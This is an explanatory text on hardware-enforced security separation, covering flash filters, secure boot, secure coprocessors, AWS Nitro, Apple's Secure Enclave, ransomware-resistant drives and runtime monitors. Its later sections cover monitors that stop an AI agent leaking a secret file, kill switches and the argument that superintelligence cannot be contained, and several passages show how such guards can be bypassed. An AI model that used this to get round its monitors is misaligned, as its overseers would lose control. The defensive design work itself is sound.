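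The filter should work from a list of allowed commands, because a list of forbidden ones may be incomplete. For example, many flash chips have a command that erases the whole chip and takes no address, so a filter that checked only addresses would let it through.

Bartock and colleagues describe a similar arrangement from Intel, which divides the flash memory into three regions. The active region holds the firmware in use, the recovery region holds a spare copy, and the staging region is where other components can write updates. The guard chip checks the maker's signature on an update before copying it out of the staging region, so the main processor can deliver an update but can't install it.

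A filter protects only the wires it sits on. On the payment server, the management controller has its own connection to the flash chip, so the designers have to reroute that connection through the filter. They also have to remove the controller's wires to the security chip's debug pins. They can disable the remaining debug connector with another fuse, though this makes it much harder for engineers to work out why a chip has failed. Authenticated debugging would let engineers keep diagnosing failures, but it adds a key that someone has to protect.

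### Secure boot, step by step

The checks also have to happen in the right order. If the main processor starts before the filter is working, it can rewrite the firmware first. Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage must pass a check before it runs. On the payment server, it works like this:

1. The power comes on and the security chip starts running the program in its ROM. It holds the main processor, the network card and the management controller in reset, a state in which they carry out no instructions. The flash filter starts in its blocking state.
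2. The ROM program copies the security chip's main code from the flash chip into private memory. It checks the public key against the fuses and the signature against the key, and then runs the copy.
3. This code reads the main processor's firmware directly from the flash chip, computes its hash and compares the result with a list that the board maker has signed.
4. If the hashes differ, the security chip replaces the active firmware with the recovery copy and checks again.
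5. The security chip releases the other components from reset, and the main processor runs the firmware.
6. The firmware checks the signature on the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system. The boot loader then checks the kernel in the same way.

This security chip reads the firmware itself and controls when the main processor starts, unlike the chip in the earlier laptop example. Such control is common in ordinary machines. Regenscheid notes that a small controller for the keyboard, fans and battery is typically the first component on a PC's board to run code, and may hold the main processor in reset until the controller is ready. Intel's design leaves the main processor without power until the security chip has verified the firmware.

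Many PCs advertised as having secure boot perform only its last step, in which firmware checks the operating system. Anyone who can rewrite the firmware can remove that check, and Bartock and colleagues warn that a chain of checks that starts in firmware, without hardware protection, is much more susceptible to attack.

Even the full sequence covers only the code present at start-up. Like the executable watchdog, it misses an attack that exploits a bug in running software without changing any files. Restarting removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but the attacker can use the same bug again.

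### Protection, detection and recovery

Regenscheid assumes that some protections will fail or prove impractical, so the guidelines cover protection against unauthorised changes, detection of any that still occur, and recovery to a good state. On the payment server, the flash filter provides protection, comparing hashes in step 3 provides detection, and restoring the spare copy in step 4 provides recovery. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* treats this scheme as the standard for firmware resiliency.

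A machine counts as "protected" if all of its critical devices meet the protection guidelines, and as "recoverable" if they can all detect and repair corruption. It is "resilient" only if it is both. This standard is demanding because a computer may contain tens or even hundreds of small processors with their own firmware. Regenscheid's list includes drives, graphics processors, power supplies and some fans. A device that can't check its own firmware may rely on another device to do so. On the payment server, the security chip could check the network card's firmware before releasing the card from reset.

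The guidelines also say that corrupting the active firmware must not, by itself, defeat the detection mechanism or make recovery impossible. A spare copy is of little use if the main processor can overwrite both copies in the same attack. If the spare copy is the same version that the attacker has just exploited, recovery also restores the weakness that let the attacker in, and the machine may be attacked and repaired repeatedly.

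The owner chooses the payment limit, so the security chip has no standard hash to compare it with. The chip can instead check that the limit falls in a sensible range, keep a backup, and return to a factory default if both copies are damaged. If that default were "no limit", an attacker could remove the limit by damaging the setting, perhaps by cutting the power while the chip was saving it. With a default of zero, the same attack would stop payments until someone came to the keypad.

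### Checks that don't run on a processor

The security chip still runs software, and the 68-byte message showed how a bug in that software could give an attacker a way to write. Macadam's *Hardsec* (2019) argues that security checks should run on circuits that aren't general computers. A system that cleans malicious data has to read the data first, so an attacker can target the cleaner. Putting several different cleaners in a row raises costs for both the attacker and the defender, and Macadam doubts that this necessarily favours the defender.

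An ordinary processor is close to a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation given the right program. A bug may therefore let an attacker run a completely different program. Careful engineering can make such bugs rare, but it is slow and expensive, and the processor itself may have flaws. Macadam's alternative is a circuit that can do very little even when its design contains a mistake.

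Fixed-function logic is circuitry that does one job and doesn't fetch and run instructions from memory. The simplest kind, such as a circuit that compares two numbers, has no memory, so its output depends only on its present inputs. A finite state machine is slightly more powerful. It has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input.

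The flash filter could be a state machine with four states: waiting, reading an address, passing and blocking. Once it is blocking, nothing the main processor sends can change its state until the message ends. If the designer made a mistake in the table of state transitions, some forbidden writes might get through. But an attacker couldn't make the filter perform a new function, as long as the inputs can't overwrite the table.

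Fixed circuits are bad at reading complicated formats. Macadam's solution is "transform and verify", a method from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Ordinary software first converts the data into a simple form, and the circuit checks only that. A date, for instance, can become the number of days since 1 January 1970, so the circuit checks one whole number instead of the names of months. On the payment server, the main processor could turn each request into a dollar amount and the payee's position on an approved list. A circuit between the mailbox and the security chip would then check both numbers.

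Suppose this circuit adds the new amount to the day's total and checks that the result is at most 10,000. It uses 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. If the company has already paid $9,000 and the attacker asks for $4,294,967,000, the true sum is 4,294,976,000. That is too large for 32 bits, so the circuit subtracts 2³² and keeps 8,704, which passes the check. The designer should have compared the amount with 10,000 minus the day's total.

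This mistake wouldn't let the attacker run a program or steal the key, so Macadam is right that the range of possible outcomes is narrower. But one of them is a payment of more than four billion dollars. A simple circuit limits what an attacker can do with a mistake and makes the mistake easier to find, but someone still has to check that the circuit enforces the right rule.

Macadam also proposes splitting the work into separate blocks joined by wires. An attacker that compromised one block couldn't rewire the others or skip the next check. In a program on an ordinary processor, a bug in one function can let an attacker change or bypass all the rest.

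### The circuit that can be rewritten

Manufacturing a custom chip is too expensive for most security jobs, and nobody can correct its circuits afterwards. Macadam observes that makers often compensate by letting software configure their security hardware, but compromised software can then subvert it. The paper instead recommends a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose small logic blocks and switchable connections form whatever circuit a configuration file specifies. One FPGA could hold both the flash filter and the payment check as separate circuits.

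An attacker who can replace an FPGA's configuration can replace the whole circuit. An FPGA often keeps its working configuration in memory that loses its contents without power, so it reloads the configuration file at every start. Hurwood (2015), in *Hardware Design*, an introduction to FPGA security, explains that the file usually comes from a nearby memory chip or from storage on the FPGA itself. Engineers can also load one through the debug port. Installing an FPGA on the payment server therefore adds a seventh route to the table. If the main processor can write to the memory chip that holds the configuration, it can turn the payment check into a circuit that approves every payment.

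An FPGA accepts a new configuration only through particular pins, so Macadam requires a management path for those pins that is physically separate from the wires carrying the data under inspection. Macadam also rejects the common shortcut of configuring part of an FPGA as a small processor and writing software for it, because that would bring back the kind of flexible machine the design is meant to avoid.

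The payment server needs several changes to stop its main processor from loading a configuration into the FPGA. The memory chip that holds the configuration should connect only to the FPGA and the management path. The FPGA's debug port should be disabled, and the FPGA should accept only files that pass a cryptographic check with a key stored in its fuses. Hurwood warns that many such protections are optional and that cheaper FPGAs may lack them. On some models, the restricted debug mode can be switched off again. Other FPGAs share a chip with an ordinary processor, and the designers would have to make sure that this processor can't load a configuration either.

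Some FPGAs can be configured only once. Hurwood describes them as an early solution for aerospace electronics, where radiation can suddenly change a chip's behaviour. The main processor could never rewrite such an FPGA, but the 32-bit mistake would stay in the payment check until someone replaced the chip.

A rewritable FPGA is only as secure as the machine at the other end of its management path. Macadam suggests a separate management network, which data centres already use, so that technicians don't have to visit every machine. But if a technician uses the same laptop for the office and management networks, an attacker on the main processor could break into the laptop over the office network and use it to send the FPGA a new configuration. To prevent this, the company could give the technician a second laptop for the management network alone, or keep that network disconnected except when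 the technician plugs in a cable for an update.

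## Where is this separation used today?

Cloud servers, phones, laptops and factories keep some security or safety functions where the main processor cannot change them. Amazon's data centres, for example, have close equivalents of the payment server's flash filter and reset control. Each of these systems protects only a few functions, and the evidence for them ranges from the maker's own description to mathematical proof.

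### Secure coprocessors of the 1990s

The Dyad project at Carnegie Mellon University dealt with computers in offices and public computer rooms, where a passer-by could alter the disk. Tygar and Yee proposed adding a secure coprocessor, a small processor with its own memory in a casing that erases the memory if someone breaks in. When the machine starts, the coprocessor takes control first. It compares the start-up program, the kernel and the system utilities on the disk with checksums in its own memory to decide whether the main processor may continue. Tygar and Yee also wanted to use the coprocessor for logs that an intruder could not rewrite. They didn't try to protect the whole computer, because heat limited a sealed package to about one circuit board and nobody could repair the parts inside.

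IBM began selling a coprocessor of this kind, the 4758, in August 1997. It was a complete computer on a card, with a 66 MHz processor, and customers could install their own software on it. Smith and Weingart (1998) explain in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the designers expected software this complex to have security flaws. They assumed that any rewritable program on the card might behave as badly as possible, and they put the most important protections in separate circuits.

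One of these circuits, the "trust ratchet", extends the lock bit to several levels. A small controller holds a number *r*, which starts at 0. The program in ROM runs first, and each program raises *r* before it hands over to the next, until the customer's application runs at *r* = 4. Only a reset can lower *r*, and a reset also sends the card's processor back to the ROM. The card has four protected pages of memory, numbered 0 to 3, and page *p* is open only while *r* ≤ *p*. The operating system starts at *r* = 2, so it can never read pages 0 and 1. The ratchet also stops the operating system from rewriting the start-up code.

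Without the ratchet, a patch might not make a compromised card trustworthy again. An attacker who had exploited the old operating system could have copied the card's private key and could then use it to sign a false statement that the card was running the new version. When Smith and Weingart wrote, no device had reached the top level of FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. The 4758 later became the first to do so.

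### Amazon's Nitro servers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out servers. Most of them run a hypervisor, a program that divides one server into several virtual machines and separates customers from the hardware. But customers can also rent a "bare metal" server, which runs no AWS software on its main processor. These customers have all the powers of an attacker who has taken over the machine. If the main processor could rewrite the firmware, a malicious customer could leave code behind for the next person to rent the server.

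The Nitro System prevents this by splitting the server into two parts, as AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes. The customer's programs run on the main board. Storage, networking and management run on Nitro Cards, which are separate computers with their own AWS-designed chips and firmware. The primary card, the Nitro Controller, also controls a Nitro Security Chip on the main board.

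While the server runs, the security chip intercepts every operation on the main board's permanent storage and on the slow buses that lead to firmware chips. The main processor therefore can't update firmware, even when the customer controls all its software. The security chip also sits between the main processor and the management controller and can act as a firewall.

The security chip's other job is to control the reset pins, which makes the following start-up sequence possible:

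1. The security chip holds the main processors and the management controller in reset.
2. The Nitro Controller starts from its own ROM and checks its firmware in stages. A Trusted Platform Module protects the keys that unlock the later stages. If anything has changed, those stages stay encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.
3. The Nitro Controller checks the main board's firmware, including the management controller's.
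4. It tells the security chip to release the reset pins, and the main processors start with the firmware that has just passed the check.

The design depends little on the type of main board. For customers who need Apple software, AWS puts a Nitro Controller in the same metal enclosure as a Mac Mini and connects the two over Thunderbolt.

The Nitro Cards also encrypt stored data and network traffic, and the unencrypted keys exist only in the cards' memory. But a bare-metal customer still sends storage and network requests to the cards, and a bug in the code that handles them could let an attacker in. AWS has proved that the Nitro Controller's code for reading control messages is free of memory errors for any network input. Those messages come from AWS's management network. An attacker on the main processor would instead send requests over the main board's connection to the cards, which the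 proof doesn't cover.

A second defence would help if the cards were compromised. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, no Nitro component opens an outgoing connection during normal operation. The Nitro Controller waits for commands and sends even its logs only when the management network requests them. A single attempt to open an outgoing connection is therefore a sign of a bug or a break-in. This rule is easy to check because nobody has to judge what a message contains. However, it wouldn't catch an attacker who hid stolen data in the answer to a legitimate request.

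AWS can still change the protected part by installing signed firmware on the cards while customers' programs keep running, so it can fix flaws quickly. Customers therefore depend on AWS to protect its signing keys and sign only sound firmware. AWS says that none of its staff can log in to a Nitro server and that maintenance goes through a limited set of logged commands.

Much of the public evidence comes from AWS itself. In late 2022, it hired the security company NCC Group to review the architecture. The review focused on specific claims about the security of Nitro's interfaces (Redford, 2023), and AWS (2026) says it affirmed all of the company's claims. An architecture review can reveal a missing safeguard or a command with too much power, but not a chip or firmware that departs from the design.

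AWS has since added the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component with stronger evidence behind it. The engine keeps virtual machines apart, and AWS now runs it on all servers with its Graviton5 processors. Mulligan, Mure and colleagues describe how they verified it with mathematical proof, because ordinary testing can't cover every path a program might take. But the engine is part of the hypervisor, so it runs on the main processor. Like the small kernel at Malvern, it makes a successful attack on shared hardware less likely. It can't replace the security chip on a bare-metal server, because such a server has no hypervisor.

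### Apple's phones and laptops

Apple's Platform Security guide describes the Secure Enclave, an area of the main chip with its own processor and ROM. The enclave handles the keys that protect the user's files, and it processes fingerprint and face data. The main processor can send it requests through a mailbox but can't read the keys. The enclave also imposes growing delays after wrong passcode guesses, so a thief who controls the main processor can't quickly try all one million six-digit codes. Apple can replace the enclave's software with a signed update, but nobody can update its ROM.

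A second protection, Kernel Integrity Protection, locks the kernel's code in memory. At start-up, the boot program loads this code into a reserved region. Once the kernel has set itself up, the memory controller rejects every write to that region, including writes by the kernel. The memory management unit also stops the processor from running code stored anywhere else with kernel privileges. Without that restriction, an attacker could run an altered copy of the kernel's code from another part of memory. Both settings stay locked until the next restart.

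This prevents the simplest attack on a security program in the kernel, which is to overwrite one of its checks. But the kernel's data has to stay writable because it changes constantly. An attacker who controlled the kernel might still alter a record of which programs have administrator rights, and the locked code would then apply the false record.

Apple's recent laptops have a hardware switch that disconnects the microphone when the lid is closed. Because the switch works without software, no program can turn the microphone back on, whatever its privileges. Apple leaves the camera connected because the closed lid covers it. Software updates can neither weaken nor adapt this protection. People who use a closed laptop with an external screen cannot use the built-in microphone, and the switch gives no protection while the laptop is open.

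Anyone can test whether a closed laptop records sound. The Secure Enclave is much harder to check, because Apple publishes a description of it but not its full design. Outsiders have to rely on that description, on certification and on researchers who take the devices apart.

### Open designs: OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two projects publish their designs so that anyone can examine them. OpenTitan is a complete security chip with a small processor, ROM and cryptographic circuits. Google announced it in 2019, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, manages it. The chip maker Nuvoton began producing commercial OpenTitan chips in 2025.

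OpenTitan can do the job of the payment server's flash filter. The chip sits on the wires between the main processor and the flash memory, and a table with one entry for each of the 256 possible command bytes determines which commands get through. Software on the chip fills in the table, so an attacker on the main processor would first have to find a bug in that software. Control over updates is split between the chip's creator, who signs the earliest rewritable code, and its owner, who signs later stages and can transfer ownership.

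Caliptra is a block of circuitry that goes inside a larger chip, such as a server processor or an AI accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched it in 2022, and version 1.0 followed in 2024. The second version added cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Caliptra records hashes of the firmware that the larger chip loads and signs a report of them, which another computer can check. The report doesn't by itself stop altered firmware from running, so someone has to act on it, for example by refusing to send the machine confidential data.

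Caliptra's design is public, but each chip maker decides how to connect the Caliptra block to the rest of the chip. The same design could be secure in one processor and exposed in another whose maker left a debug port open.

### Drives that refuse to overwrite

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Backups help only if the attackers can't destroy them. *Timelock Drive* (Rosenblum, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 95 percent of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had targeted their backups, and two-thirds of those attempts succeeded. Software on the main processor usually manages the backups, so an attacker with full control of that processor can delete them.

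*TEE-aided Write Protection Against Privileged Data Tampering* (Zhao and Mannan, 2019) describes Inuksuk, a design that moves the protection into the drive. It uses a commercial self-encrypting drive, which can make part of its storage read-only until it receives a secret key. Programs can read the protected copies at any time but can't change them. The Trusted Platform Module releases the key only to a small updating program, which runs in a special mode of Intel and AMD processors that suspends the operating system. The updater copies new versions of the user's files to the protected area and keeps the old ones. To delete a file, the user has to select it in the updater's file browser.

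The computer can't do anything else while the updater runs. Copying 50 photographs (85.6 megabytes) took about 23 seconds, and switching between the operating system and the updater took two to four seconds. Zhao and Mannan suggest updating at idle times or using a separate backup machine. They based their argument for the design's security on an analysis of possible attacks and didn't run any ransomware against it.

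The updater runs on the main processor, so Inuksuk depends on the special mode working correctly. It also depends on the drive's firmware. Zhao and Mannan note that some drives accept undocumented commands for installing unsigned firmware, and an attacker who knew such a command could remove the write protection.

Timelock Drive uses a much simpler rule. A checker sits between the computer and the drive, the same position as the 2021 proposal's content watchdog, and it doesn't try to recognise harmful changes. It only prevents anyone from overwriting a locked block of data too soon. Each block goes through three states:

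- A **free** block accepts writes.
- A **frozen** block rejects them. The computer freezes a block after writing to it and sets a waiting time δ.
- A block in **countdown** still rejects writes. The countdown begins when the computer asks to unfreeze the block, at time *t*, and the block becomes free after *t* + δ.

An attacker who takes over the computer can immediately ask to unfreeze every block, but then has to wait for δ. If δ is 30 days and the owner notices the attack on day 10, every protected version from before the attack is still there. The drive also records when each lock began, so the owner can discard anything the attacker locked after taking over. Rosenblum and colleagues cite a median of five days to detect an intrusion in 2024, with at least 99 percent detected within five months.

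The checker needs a record of each block's state, which would take about two gigabytes of memory for every terabyte of storage. That is too much for a small controller, so the main processor stores the records. For each group of records, the checker computes a cryptographic tag from their contents, their address, a counter and a secret key. The main processor has to return the records and the tag with every write. If it has altered the records, the tag doesn't match, and if it returns an old version, the counter is wrong. The checker has to store only the counters, which take about two megabytes per terabyte. Tygar and Yee had suggested something similar for the checksums in Dyad.

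The checker has only about 400 lines of code. Rosenblum and colleagues proved that no sequence of commands can skip the waiting time, and that the checker can correctly rebuild its records after a power cut. The proof assumes that separate, unverified code passes commands to the drive correctly. In a test with 18 ransomware samples, the team recovered the files every time.

On solid-state drives, the checker added 0.4 percent to execution time and reduced throughput by 0.5 percent. For these measurements, it ran on the same computer as the software under test. The ransomware test used a separate Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, connected by a network cable that would have distorted the speed results. The figures are therefore an estimate of the overhead that a checker inside a drive might add.

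The larger drawback is the space that old versions take up. If a company's files change by 20 gigabytes a day and δ is 30 days, the drive needs about 600 gigabytes for them. An attacker could also fill all the free space with junk and lock it for years. The old versions would survive, but the company would need a new drive to save anything else.

### A phone made of separate computers

OctopOS is a research system that applies separation to almost every part of a phone. Apple reserves its Secure Enclave mostly for its own functions, whereas OctopOS would let outside developers run banking or medical programs on dedicated hardware. *Minimizing a Smartphone's TCB for Security-Critical Programs* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2023) describes a phone divided into several domains, each with its own processor and memory. One domain runs an ordinary operating system and its apps, others run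 protected programs, and each input or output device has its own domain. The domains share no memory and communicate only through hardware mailboxes.

Suppose a protected program has to set the dose on an insulin pump. It requests sole use of the pump's domain for one minute from a resource manager. The manager restarts that domain, which clears anything a previous program left behind, and gives the program the mailbox. The manager is untrusted, so the program reads the mailbox's status to confirm that no other program has access and that its own access will last long enough. It then checks a Trusted Platform Module's record of the software running in the pump's domain. The hardware prevents the manager from taking the mailbox back or restarting the program's domain or the pump's until the minute is up.

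This arrangement means fewer components have to withstand an attack. A phone's main processor is too complicated to verify, but its flaws can't expose the insulin program if the two never share hardware. Only a few simple circuits interact with both sides, including the mailboxes and the circuit that blocks restarts. Yao and colleagues proved 20 properties of these circuits, and in the process found and corrected a mistake in the logic for handing over a mailbox. The storage domain is an exception because protected programs share it with everything else, so an attacker who compromised it could delete those programs' data.

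The team built a prototype from a commercial processor and an FPGA. The extra hardware would need about 166 million transistors, nearly all of them for memory. That is around 1 percent of the 15 billion in the Apple A15, a 2021 phone chip. The prototype's speed depended on where a program ran:

| Test | Ordinary computer | OctopOS, ordinary program | OctopOS, protected program |
|---|---|---|---|
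| Sort 100 files over a network | 3.84 s | 3.86 s | Not tested |
| Network speed | 943 Mbit/s | 943 Mbit/s | 0.567 Mbit/s |
| Read, hash and send a 1 MB file | 0.23 s | Not tested | 1.75 s |
| Energy for that task | 0.63 J | Not tested | 2.03 J |

Ordinary programs ran at almost full speed, but protected ones were slower because they ran on slow processors. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the network slowdown to a workaround for a faulty component and expect a fix to make the network about ten times faster. The energy use matters little for occasional tasks. Starting the prototype's banking program took 2.4 seconds and 3.21 joules, so a thousand starts would use about 5 percent of a typical phone battery. A more noticeable drawback is that programs have to take turns. When a protected program used the storage, the ordinary system lost access to it for 2.6 seconds.

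The prototype's separation is incomplete because all of its domains share a clock, and those on the FPGA share a power supply. The insulin pump was simulated, so the results are good evidence about the mailboxes and the costs but not about a finished medical device.

### Emergency stops and industrial safety systems

Industrial engineers separated safety from ordinary control long before AI became a concern. In a chemical plant, an ordinary controller might keep the pressure in a tank at 8 bar by adjusting a valve. A separate safety controller, with its own sensor and its own shut-off valve, cuts the supply at 12 bar whatever the ordinary controller does. The emergency stop on an industrial robot works on the same principle. Pressing the button opens a safety circuit, which cuts power to the motors, and the software that plans the robot's movements can't close the circuit again.

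*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, traces this tradition to standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 10218, for industrial robots. Engineers list the possible hazards and give each safety function an integrity level. A level 3 function that is needed less than once a year may fail at most one time in a thousand.

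Suppose the tank's ordinary controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once every ten years, and the safety controller fails one time in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, an accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. That estimate would not hold if the controllers shared a sensor, because one false reading could mislead both. It also would not hold against an attacker who had taken over the ordinary controller, because they could raise the pressure whenever they liked, including when the safety controller was out of service for maintenance.

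Plant engineers can still reprogram the safety controller from a workstation, but on many models a physical key switch must be in the programming position first. This is a good defence unless somebody leaves the switch in that position.

The separation is useful for robots that run on AI models because a harmlessly worded instruction can still lead to a dangerous movement. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands, in addition to checks on the instructions. A separate speed limiter, for instance, doesn't need information about why the robot is moving. An emergency stop is simplest for machines that are safe when they stop. Cutting the power usually prevents harm from a robot arm, but it makes a drone in flight fall.

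### The systems compared

| System | Function moved | What blocks the main processor | Who can still change the protected part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dyad** | Start-up checks, logs | Separate processor in a tamper-resistant casing | The coprocessor's operators | Research design |
| **IBM 4758** | Keys and sensitive programs | Separate card; ratchet circuit inside it | The owner of each software layer, through signed updates; nobody for the ROM | Top-level FIPS 140-1 certification |
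| **AWS Nitro** | Firmware protection, start-up, storage, networking | Security chip on the firmware buses and reset pins | AWS, through signed updates | AWS documents, commissioned review, proofs for some components |
| **Secure Enclave** | Keys, passcode limits, fingerprint and face data | Separate processor reached through a mailbox | Apple, through signed updates; nobody for the ROM | Apple's description, certification, outside research |
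| **Apple's kernel lock** | Protection of kernel code | Memory controller and locked settings | Nobody until restart; Apple through system updates | Apple's description, outside research |
| **Apple's microphone switch** | Microphone disconnection | Open circuit when the lid is closed | Nobody, short of altering the laptop | Apple's description; simple to test |
| **OpenTitan** | Start-up checks, keys, flash filtering | Separate chip on the flash wires | The chip's creator and owner, through signed updates | Public design, commercial chips |
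| **Caliptra** | Records of firmware hashes | Separate block inside a larger chip | The chip maker, through signed updates | Public design |
| **Inuksuk** | Write protection for file copies | Drive that demands a secret key | The drive's maker; the updater can add files | Prototype with speed tests; security argued only |
| **Timelock Drive** | Delay before overwriting | Checker between computer and drive | Nobody through the drive's commands | Proof of the checker; recovery from 18 ransomware samples |
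| **OctopOS** | Protected programs and device control | Separate processors and memories, joined by mailboxes | Nobody for the circuits; whoever supplies each domain's software | Proof of the key circuits; FPGA prototype |
| **Industrial safety systems** | Emergency shutdown | Separate controller, sensors and power circuit | Plant engineers, often with a physical key | Safety standards and failure analysis, mainly for accidental faults |

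## What can a simple fixed guard decide?

A guard that nobody can alter helps only if it can recognise what it should stop. The rule in Timelock Drive is easy to apply because it depends only on a clock and a record of each block's state. But mathematicians have proved that no procedure can correctly apply a rule such as "block harmful programs" to every program. A guard can often check something simpler instead.

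### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and halting it before a step that would break one. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor can use a record of what the program has done so far, but it has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs.

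Write a run of the program as a sequence of steps, σ = s₁s₂s₃…, and let P(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. An enforceable rule has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself. A program obeys the rule exactly when P(σ) holds for every run σ that the program can produce.
- Nothing can repair a bad beginning. If P fails for a finite run τ, it fails for every longer run that starts with τ. Otherwise the monitor would have to let a violation pass in the hope that the program made up for it later, and the program might stop first.
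- Every bad run goes wrong at a definite point. If P fails for σ, it already fails for the first *i* steps of σ, for some finite *i*.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. "Only administrators may open this file" is one, because the violation happens when someone else opens the file.

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because however long a request has waited, an answer might still come. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller act. A monitor that can hold steps back and release them later can enforce somewhat more. For example, it could hold the customer's payment until the seller delivers.

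Adding a deadline, such as 60 seconds, turns the rule about answers into a safety property. The monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor halts the program.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Messages reveal nothing about the secret file" for a different reason. Suppose an AI agent reads the file and then emails "See you on Tuesday". Whether this reveals anything depends on whether the agent would have sent the same words if the file had said something else, which the monitor cannot determine because it observes only one run.

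### A guard with one bit of memory

The monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead: no network messages after the program reads the secret file. Schneider writes such rules as security automata. A security automaton consists of:

- a countable set of states, Q;
- a set of starting states, Q₀ ⊆ Q;
- a countable set of input symbols, I, which stand for the steps a program can take;
- a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which gives the set of states that can follow each combination of state and step.

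The automaton keeps a set of current states, Q′, which starts as Q₀. When the program is about to take step *s*, the automaton replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over every q in Q′. If the result is empty, the monitor halts the program before the step happens.

The rule about the secret file needs two states, "clean" and "exposed", and the automaton starts in "clean". Each step is a "read" (of the secret file), a "send" (of a network message) or "other". The table gives the next state.

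| Current state | read | send | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | Exposed | Clean | Clean |
| **Exposed** | Exposed | None: halt | Exposed |

In the sequence *send, other, read, other*, the automaton goes through clean, clean, exposed and exposed, so the monitor allows the whole run. The message did no harm because it was sent before the read. In the sequence *other, read, other, send*, the automaton goes through clean, exposed and exposed, and then has no state to move to, so the monitor halts the program before the message is sent.

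In hardware, this guard needs one bit of memory, which behaves like the lock bit described earlier. A restart that clears the bit must also erase whatever the program kept from the file. Otherwise the program could save a copy under another name, restart and send the copy.

Schneider's method assumes that the program can't write to the automaton's state or transitions, which hardware separation ensures. It also assumes that the symbols match what happens on the computer. The symbol "send" has to cover every way the computer can send a message, which may include a printer, a Bluetooth chip and a shared folder that another program uploads. In the 2021 watchdog design, the guard on the drive could detect the reading and the guard on the network could detect the message. To enforce this rule, the two guards would need a connection that the main processor couldn't interfere with.

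Under the stricter rule, an agent that has read the file can't send even a harmless message. Schneider notes that a monitor can always enforce a stronger rule than the one its owner wants, at the risk of forbidding acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids every run prevents all leaks but makes the computer useless.

### From counting to judging

Several useful jobs need little more than this one-bit guard.

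| Task | What the guard stores | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching a hash** | A list of approved hashes | Whether an approved program is safe |
| **Limiting a rate** | A running total and a clock | Whether each permitted action is honest |
| **Requiring a regular signal** | The time since the last valid signal | Whether the sender is right that all is well |
| **Judging harm** | No complete rule exists | |

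A rate limit reduces harm without identifying which requests are harmful. If the payment server's security chip signs at most $10,000 in payments a day and the company notices a thief after five days, the thief has taken no more than $50,000, even if the chip can't tell a false invoice from a real one.

A dead-man switch is a timer that needs a regular signal. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* includes one as a trigger for its kill switch, which puts a device into safe mode if an "All-OK" signal stops arriving. An attacker who cuts the connection therefore triggers the safe mode they wanted to prevent. Each signal needs a signature and a new number, or the main processor could record an earlier signal and replay it. The timer only counts, and whoever sends the signal makes the hard judgement. If that person approves every signal out of habit, the timer adds little protection.

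A simple fixed guard can't reliably judge whether an action is harmful. It would need facts about the world that aren't in the data it receives, and a complete definition of harm, which nobody has written. A command that deletes temporary files may differ only in a name from one that deletes the customer database, and a $400 payment to a new supplier consists of the same bytes whether or not the supplier exists.

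### Rice's theorem

Even a perfect definition of harm wouldn't be enough to judge every program in advance. The reason is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program called Contrary that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it stops exactly when the procedure's answer is that it doesn't, so the procedure is wrong.

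In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No general procedure can decide whether a password checker accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs stop on the same inputs.

A program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete the company's files if it finds one. To decide whether this program is harmful, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742. Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, though, and questions about its text, such as whether the file has a certain hash, remain easy.

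### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as its input and can act on the world. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that answers whether running R on D would harm anyone. The proof runs as follows:

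1. Suppose Harm always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the second part.
4. Using Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

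To connect this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and that at least one of its operations harms people. They acknowledge that approximate methods may work with a small error rate, and that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They consider these restrictions too severe for a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty.

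The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers need to reason about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

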